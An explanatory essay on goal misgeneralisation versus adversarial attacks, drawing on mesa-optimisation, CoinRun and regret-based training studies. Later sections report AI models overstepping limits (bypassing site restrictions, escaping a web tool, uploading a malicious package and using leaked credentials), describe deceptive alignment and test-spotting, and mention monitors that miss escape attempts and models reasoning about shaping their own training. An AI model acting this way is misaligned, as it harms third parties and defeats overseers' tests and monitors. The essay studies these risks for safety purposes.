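*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that lower the loss, but the network it produces may not be one. For example, a bottle cap holds water in because a designer optimised its shape, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues think image classifiers generally don't search either.

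A network that plans its actions is different. If training produces one, it has an objective that no programmer wrote. Training merely kept an objective that led to good scores on the training data. Their example is an agent (a program that chooses actions) trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Two objectives then fit equally well:

$$O_{\text{base}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if it reached a door}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad O_{\text{alt}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if it reached something red}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

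The goals of reaching a door and reaching a red object lead to the same behaviour in every training maze, so both earn the same reward. They lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent that then heads for the red objects pseudo-aligned.

A household robot could be trained to pick up toys and put them in the toy box in homes where the box is always red. If it learned to put toys in the red container, then in a home with a blue toy box and a red wood stove, it would find every toy, steer around the cat, open the stove and put the toys inside.

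### Losing competence or keeping it

A robot can also fail in a strange house by getting stuck in the hallway. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) distinguishes this failure, where the robot's capabilities don't carry over to the new house, from the one at the stove, where its capabilities carry over but its objective doesn't. Mikulik proposed treating robustness as two dimensions, capability and alignment, instead of one. More robustness is then not always better, because the family would much prefer a robot that gets lost to one that reliably reaches the stove.

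Mikulik admitted that neither dimension had an obvious measure. A commenter suggested measuring capability by inferring from the system's behaviour what it seems to be pursuing, then counting the training steps a new system needs to pursue the same thing equally well.

### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced goal misgeneralisation, where a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one intended in training. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

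In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin against a wall at the right end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

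The agent might have learned to go to the wall or to move right. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which supports "move right". But the agent also contained a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward, and the critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall. A visible coin had no discernible effect on those values. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it harder to say what the agent's goal was.

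The agent did not ignore the coin completely. It missed the coin less often than would an agent that could not see it and only bumped into it by chance. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer.

Sometimes it is unclear which goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That is a mistake if the designers wanted it to reach lines, but the training gave no evidence of whether shape or colour mattered.

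For a stricter definition, they compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One averages over goals that the agent might be pursuing, and the other averages over fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{goal}}(\tau)>p_{\text{rule}}(\tau)$$

They tried this on a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the target's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed under the calculation, while one that wandered at random until it crossed a familiar route had about 7%. The researchers had constructed these paths, so the test shows that the definition works on clear cases. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

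### An adversary that moves the cheese

Even if moving 2% of the coins largely repairs CoinRun, somebody first has to realise that the coin's position matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked whether an adversary could automatically find levels like the ones with moved coins.

In one of their tasks, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. A level is "distinguishing" if going to the corner and going to the cheese require different behaviour. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then earns at most α less on average than a perfect mouse. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within ε of the best average reward. If α is no larger than ε, training may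 stop at the mouse that always goes to the corner. For example, if α = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and a perfect mouse earns 1 on every level, this mouse earns at least 99.9% of the best possible reward, so the average doesn't reveal the problem.

Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level ℓ and what the policy π earns there:

$$G(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell),\qquad \min_\pi\max_\ell G(\pi;\ell)$$

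V is the average reward. An adversary picks the levels with the most regret, and training lowers the policy's regret on them. If a mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps picking levels with the cheese somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best average reward on any mixture of the available levels. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy does as well as possible in every level and has no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of the optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and at most ε on average over any mixture.

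This is the same contest as Mądry's adversarial training, except that the adversary chooses whole levels instead of pixel changes. The experiments compared this method with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels. In the cheese maze, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones to learn the right goal, while all the regret-based methods learned it with 1%. The best adversary worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

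That adversary knew the highest reward possible in each level, which engineers seldom know. On a harder task, in which the agent collects keys to open chests, an adversary that had to estimate this figure did worse than ordinary training. An adversary that could only rearrange existing levels also achieved nothing when none of them was distinguishing. The guarantee covers only levels that the simulator can produce and rewards correctly, so the adversary will never find a blue toy box if the robot's simulator cannot show one.

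### One robot under both threats

Suppose instead that the robot has the right goal, but a guest with a grudge sticks a patterned label on a medicine bottle. The camera's network classifies the bottle as a toy, so the robot puts it in the toy box, where a child finds it.

| | Medicine in the toy box | Toys in the stove |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input | The guest | Nobody on purpose: the family owns a blue toy box |
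| What searches for the failure | The guest's program, which tries out labels | Nothing searches for a harmful input, but the robot's planner searches for ways to fill the stove |
| Whether competence survives | Not in recognising the bottle | Yes |
| What greater capability does | Makes ordinary errors rarer and may make attacks more expensive | Gets more toys into the stove |
| Which tests reveal it | A deliberate search for bad labels | Trials in homes where the toy box is not red |
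| Which remedies apply | Training on hostile labels, a second sensor, refusing doubtful objects | More varied training homes, regret-based training, oversight of the robot's actions |

One commenter on Mikulik's note expected capability failures to go away with scale and alignment failures to get worse. The first prediction is plausible for ordinary mistakes but too optimistic under attack, since superhuman Go programs still lost to opponents trained against them. The second follows if the goal stays wrong, because a more capable system is better at achieving it. Mikulik points out that a capable enough system might also hinder people who tried to switch it off.

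Langosco and colleagues write that failures of capability carry only the risk of accidents due to incompetence, while an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. This overlooks attackers, who can choose which accident to cause. An attacked robot can do serious harm without being able to plan it, because the attacker does the planning.

Tests for one threat can miss the other. If 2% of customers' toy boxes are not red, a trial in 150 randomly chosen homes has a 95% chance of including at least one home with such a box, and the robot's behaviour there will be easy to notice. The same trial will almost certainly not include a hostile label. A robot that correctly identifies the toy box and the stove, but then puts the toys in the stove, would pass even a thorough test of attacks on its camera.

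Defending a network against adversarial inputs can make a wrong goal more harmful. Training on hostile labels makes the robot better at recognising toys, so a robot with the wrong goal will burn more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a published warning that making capabilities more robust without correcting the goal could lead to worse outcomes.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

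Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks of advanced AI according to features that call for different remedies, such as who, if anyone, has bad intent. The paper comes from Google DeepMind and has four areas:

- Misuse: the user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
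- Mistakes: the system causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Jailbreaks belong under misuse. The stove case belongs under misalignment, because the paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias that the model learned in training. The medicine bottle is harder to place. It is not misuse, because the guest is not the robot's user, and it is not misalignment, because the robot does not know it is doing harm. By these definitions it is a mistake. But Shah and colleagues expect testing and other standard engineering practices to control mistakes because mistakes involve no adversary. The bottle case does involve an adversary, who can get around ordinary testing. The paper says that its areas overlap and do not cover everything,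 and an attack by a third party seems to be one of the gaps.

For misuse, the paper recommends securing the model against theft, restricting who may use it, training it to refuse, and monitoring. For misalignment, it recommends that developers first try to train a system with the right aims, using better oversight and more careful choice of training situations. In case that fails, it recommends treating the finished system like an employee who might be disloyal, by limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

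The second line also helps against attackers. A lock that stops the robot from opening a hot stove prevents a fire whether the robot went there because of a wrong goal or a hostile label. But the lock only protects against that particular harm, so it would not keep medicine out of the toy box.

### The misread panda

Comments on *2-D Robustness* challenged the distinction between capability and goals. When someone asked for a failure of capability that was not also a failure of objective, another commenter suggested a classifier that mislabels a picture of a panda, since a classifier does not plan and so only its capability can have failed. But the error could also be described as a failure of objective. On that description, the classifier's objective should have been to classify pandas accurately, and it turned out to have a different one.

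One reply was that, if capability is not to blame, the fault lies in the objective the engineers set. Training adjusts a classifier to lower its loss on ordinary pictures, and non-robust features help lower it. On this view, the classifier learned to meet the objective it was trained on and did not develop a different goal.

The same commenter gave a clearer example, a robot that plans by searching for actions that score highly under a hand-written reward function. In an unfamiliar place the search may be too hard, and the robot performs badly even though its objective has not changed. A determined sceptic can still find some other objective that the poor behaviour serves perfectly. The commenter accepted that no general method separates abilities from aims without further assumptions, but thought the sceptic's argument went too far. People can often tell incompetence from a wrong aim, for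 instance by retraining the system a little or changing its instructions and seeing how it responds.

The reply is persuasive because attributing an objective to a system is useful only if it predicts something new. Hubinger and colleagues note that one can credit even a bottle cap with the objective of behaving exactly as it does, but that objective predicts nothing new. "Move right" is worth attributing to the CoinRun agent because it predicted that the agent would go through a wall it had never been able to pass. In the panda example, "answer whatever this network answers" predicts nothing that the network's own calculations don't.

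The line between these cases is blurred. A classifier that identifies water birds by the water has no plans, but "look for water" predicts its mistakes in new pictures. Langosco and colleagues accept that abilities and goals are hard to separate in systems trained on labelled examples, and chose reinforcement learning partly for this reason.

The comparison of the two threats also mixes two separate questions, whether an attacker chose the input and whether competence survives. All four combinations occur:

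| | Competence lost | Competence kept |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker chose the input | The altered panda, the label on the bottle | A jailbreak |
| Nobody chose it to cause harm | A photograph taken in fog | The CoinRun agent, the toys in the stove |

A jailbreak uses a hostile input, like the panda image, and leaves the model's competence intact, as in the CoinRun agent, but the harmful aim comes from the user. The guest could also exploit the robot's wrong goal directly by putting a red heater in the playroom.

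### A common cause in the training data

Both threats are possible because training data settle how a system behaves only on inputs like those in the data. Write f and g for two rules that a network could learn. If

$$f(x)=g(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the training data},$$

then no score computed on those data can prefer f to g. What the network learns depends on other things, such as which rule is simpler for its design. A rule for recognising toys may agree with the intended one on every training photograph and differ on a bottle with a patterned label. A goal may agree with the intended one in every training home and differ where the toy box is blue. Langosco and colleagues call this underspecification, and they compare goal misgeneralisation to the use of unreliable features in classifiers.

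More varied data help with both problems by eliminating some of the wrong rules. But an attacker can still look for inputs on which the remaining rules fail.

### Systems that wait for a shift

A family that buys a blue toy box exposes the robot's goal by accident. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a system that could itself look for the difference between training and use. In deceptive alignment, a system has its own objective but has learned enough about the training objective to pursue it during training so that training will not change the system. It could then act on its own objective once it had evidence that training was over.

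An ordinary distribution shift would expose a wrong goal by accident, but a deceptive system would be monitoring its inputs for such a shift. The tester would therefore have to fool the system by making the test look like real use.

Suppose the system misbehaves only when it assigns at least a 99% probability to being in real use, and that one situation in ten is a test. The odds of real use start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 99 to 1, so a clue that is 11 times as common in real use as in tests is enough. If half of all situations were tests, the clue would have to be 99 times as common. More testing therefore helps, but no amount is enough if the system sees a clue that never appears in tests, such as an event that happened after training ended.

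Regret-based training has the same limit. It could remove this behaviour only if the adversary could create situations that the system mistook for real use. Even the best estimate of regret would not help if such situations never arose.

### Errors in the model that scores the system

Adversarial examples can also arise during training, without an outside attacker. Developers often cannot write down a reward for qualities such as helpfulness or tidiness, so they ask people to rate some results, train a second network (a reward model) to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. Adam Gleave and Euan McLean argued in 2023 that a system trained this way may exploit errors in the reward model.

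The reward model's score for a result y is the true quality plus an error:

$$\hat r(y)=r(y)+e(y)$$

Training selects results with a high total, so it favours a large error e as much as a large quality r. If quality and error follow independent bell curves of equal width, about half of a winning result's lead over the average comes from error. Rare but very large errors are worse. Suppose a perfectly tidy room scores 10, but a room with a patterned blanket thrown over the toys scores 50 because the pattern causes an error in the reward model. A robot that happens to try this will learn to use the blanket. Training has then found an adversarial example for the reward model without an attacker.

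The robot with the blanket connects the two threats more directly than anything else here. The robot learns its behaviour from an error in the reward model's judgement, and this could become a goal that it pursues in every home. Making reward models resistant to adversarial inputs therefore also helps prevent wrong goals. The example doesn't meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires the system to score poorly on the reward it was trained for, because the robot scores very well.

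### Harmful actions without an attacker

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes problems with its Claude models that did not start with a hostile prompt. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

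These cases show that a capable model can overstep its limits with no attacker involved. They are much weaker evidence about its goals, because the model's actions fit two explanations. Training may have taught it to finish the task, when its developers intended it to finish the task within the rules. Those two aims are compatible whenever a task has a permitted solution. Or the model may have failed to recognise some of the restrictions as restrictions, which would be a failure of capability.

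More serious incidents let researchers test such explanations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

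The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then restarted the model from points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

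This experiment tests Mythos 5 in the same way that the passable wall tested the CoinRun agent. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not reduce the attacks, which suggests that mistaking it for a simulation was not the whole cause. Claude Opus 4.7 shows that a model can do similar damage for a different reason. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

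Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued a narrow task recklessly and interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to conceal anything. On this evidence, a goal that omits harm to others explains the incidents better than a hidden goal does. The finding is only moderately strong, because Anthropic was assessing its own models and relied mainly on their written reasoning, which it says can omit what a model is thinking.

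The behaviour did not depend on the configuration error either. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests of Mythos 5, and the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), with effects on real people and organisations. The tests ran without the safeguards that normally come with Anthropic's general-release models, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

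In a simulated copy of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate the risk on the real internet.

Elsewhere, Anthropic has described simulated cases in which a model disobeyed a user in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation. These look more like the model pursuing goals of its own, which is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues feared. But researchers built the scenarios to find such behaviour, so the cases show that it can occur, not how often.

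Some defences work without anyone knowing what goal the model was pursuing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model's attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the filters against jailbreaks, it can miss some attempts. Another Anthropic monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI incident because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Those claims were in effect an adversarial input to the monitor, although nobody had attacked the model.

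### Reasoning about training

Deceptive alignment requires a system that can work out how its actions will affect its training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found such reasoning in a current language model while reading records of standard tests. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action taken now might be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

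The finding removes one reason to think deceptive alignment is far-fetched, since a model can evidently think about its own training without being told to. It is not evidence of a wrong goal, because in the examples GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. Højmark and Newman point out that the same reasoning could preserve a bad goal. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of the model's habit, during reinforcement learning, of working out what would earn a reward.

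OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes wrote requests for its output to be left out of training or given a negative reward. At other times it reasoned about what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. The requests for a negative reward suggest that this model was not hiding from its trainers, but a model that had learned to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning would not appear in a report of this kind.

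Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for this reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) offers a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. If the method works for misaligned traits, developers could trace a wrong goal to the part of training that rewards it without first finding an input that exposes it.
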